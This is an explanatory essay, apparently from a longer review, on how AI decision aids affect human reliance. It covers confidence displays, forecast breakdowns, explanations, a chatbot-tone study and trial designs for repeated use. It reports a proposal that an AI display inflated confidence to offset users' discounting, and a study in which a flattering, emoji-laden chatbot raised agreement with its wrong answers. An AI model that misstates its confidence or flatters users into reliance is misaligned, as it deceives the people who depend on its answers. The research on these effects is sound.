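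A similar problem arises when a system overstates its confidence to offset people's doubts. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, presents early evidence that people can perform better with an AI that appears more confident than it is, even if its real confidence figures are accurate. Suppose people treat a stated 80% as 65% and a stated 95% as 80%. When the AI's real confidence is 80%, showing 95% leads them to give its advice the right weight. But the inflated figure would mislead anyone who takes it at face value, and people who notice that "95%" is right only 80% of the time have good reason to discount it further.

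### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation can prevent double counting by showing what a forecast already includes. Feddersen tested this with about 230 people, who reviewed a program's sales forecasts for food products at Walmart. One version of the software showed only the forecast, a second broke it down into parts, and a third also let people redraw the parts. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, the program started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for Mondays, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which gives about 70. A manager who can see that the forecast already includes 43.1 units for the holiday has no reason to raise it for the same reason.

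Showing people the parts of the forecast reduced the harm they did by adjusting it. Letting them edit the parts led to worse results than showing them nothing, perhaps because a single change to the general level can shift all 14 days of a forecast. People were nevertheless most satisfied with the version that explained nothing. In an early trial with ten people, about half were confused about something important, and Feddersen warns that transparency can overwhelm untrained users.

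The payment rule encouraged some of the bad adjustments, because participants earned a bonus for improving on the program and lost nothing for doing worse. They also received no information that the program lacked, so the experiment shows that a breakdown can discourage pointless changes, but not that it helps people make useful ones. The evidence that it helps with useful changes comes from the demand-forecasting experiment in which people made smaller errors once they knew which information the algorithm used.

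Explanations that justify an answer have done worse in tests. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite one study in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answers were wrong, and another in which people kept rejecting a more accurate model's answers even though it explained them. A fluent explanation can support a false answer as easily as a true one, so it does little to help users tell them apart.

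Information about a system's past performance is more useful than explanations of single recommendations for deciding when to trust it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose telling users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. A driver who learned that her app's estimates were poor in snow could rely on it less when it snowed. An explanation of tonight's route would not help her do that.

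### A warm chatbot and the decision to check

Chatbot users can often look an answer up, so a design could also succeed by prompting them to check. Yazan and colleagues studied whether a chatbot's tone affects this. They analysed data from 199 people who each answered six multiple-choice questions and were shown a chatbot's answer to each one. The chatbot was right on three randomly selected questions and wrong on the other three. About half the participants saw a neutral version. The others saw the same answers in a warm style that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

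Warmth made no clear difference to whether people checked, which depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary web pages on all six questions, while 63 never visited any. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere.

Warmth did make people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. In the researchers' model, it roughly doubled the odds, so someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one. The estimated effect for right answers was nearly the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers emphasise a danger specific to wrong answers. A simpler reading is that warmth made people agree more in general, which would raise reliance without improving calibration. The evidence is also modest, since warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people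 got right, and participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. One question was which animals other than primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a later study of elephants became more famous, and many websites wrongly put elephants first. Checking probably works better for everyday facts.

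Yazan and colleagues recommend checking a chatbot's answers with other AI tools. People who did this were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. A second AI may mostly reassure people about correct answers, and it may repeat the first one's mistake if both draw on the same websites. When the chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about how chatbots work did better, even though they did not check more often. This is a correlation, but it suggests that how people judge conflicting sources may matter more than how many they open.

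### Testing a design over repeated use

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how people use a design once it is familiar. Participants made 20 forecasts, eight financial decisions or six choices about trivia. People may read a warning carefully on the first day but click it away by the hundredth. Reliance can also change quickly, as it did among the students who learned from feedback to distrust a misleading chatbot.

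Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They recommend measuring four effects. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system for ten months and records how accurate four groups of doctors are in the last month:

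| Group of doctors | Correct diagnoses in month ten |
|---|---|
| Never had the system | 80% |
| Receive it for the first time in month ten | 88% |
| Have had it throughout | 84% |
| Had it for nine months, then lost it | 77% |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the system for the first time, here 88 − 80 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the change from long use, 84 − 88 = −4 points. These add up to the global effect, 84 − 80 = 4 points, which is the hospital's gain from adopting the system permanently. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have lost the system and those who never had it. It is 77 − 80 = −3 points, so using the system has weakened the doctors' own judgement.

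A one-day study would find only the 8-point benefit. A ten-month study that compared only permanent users with non-users would find the 4-point benefit, but it would not show the hospital that a better design might recover another 4 points, or why the benefit had shrunk. Doctors may have started accepting the system's errors, or grown tired of its alerts and begun to ignore good ones. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out. Researchers can also record what the system would have recommended in cases where doctors don't see its recommendation, and count accepted wrong recommendations separately from rejected right ones.

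Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Some people always have the system, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. Their illustration has 20 people and five periods. With ten periods, the design needs at least 20 people to put one in every group, and more for precise results. If researchers care only about the global effect, comparing permanent users with non-users makes better use of a small number of people.

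Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the same person sees a recommendation. The Dane County bail trial worked this way. The method is efficient, but it can give the wrong answer if people change as they see more recommendations. Suppose a system raises doctors' accuracy by 8 points at first, but eventually by only 2 if they see it on every case. In a trial where doctors see it on half of their cases, the benefit might fall only to 5 points, which would overstate what a hospital would eventually gain by using the system on every case. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis of the bail trial found no sign that recommendations affected later cases, but that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

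Their method assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trial and gives one recommendation for each decision. It therefore suits software that reads scans better than a chatbot, which its maker may update several times a year.

Researchers could use the same staggered plan to test a design rather than a whole system. Everyone in a forecasting department would have the algorithm, but warnings about unusual cases would start and stop at different times for different people. Researchers could compare forecasters who had just started getting warnings with those who had received them for a long time, to see whether people stop noticing them. They could also study forecasters whose warnings had stopped, to see whether they had learned to spot unusual cases themselves or had come to assume that a forecast without a warning needs no checking.
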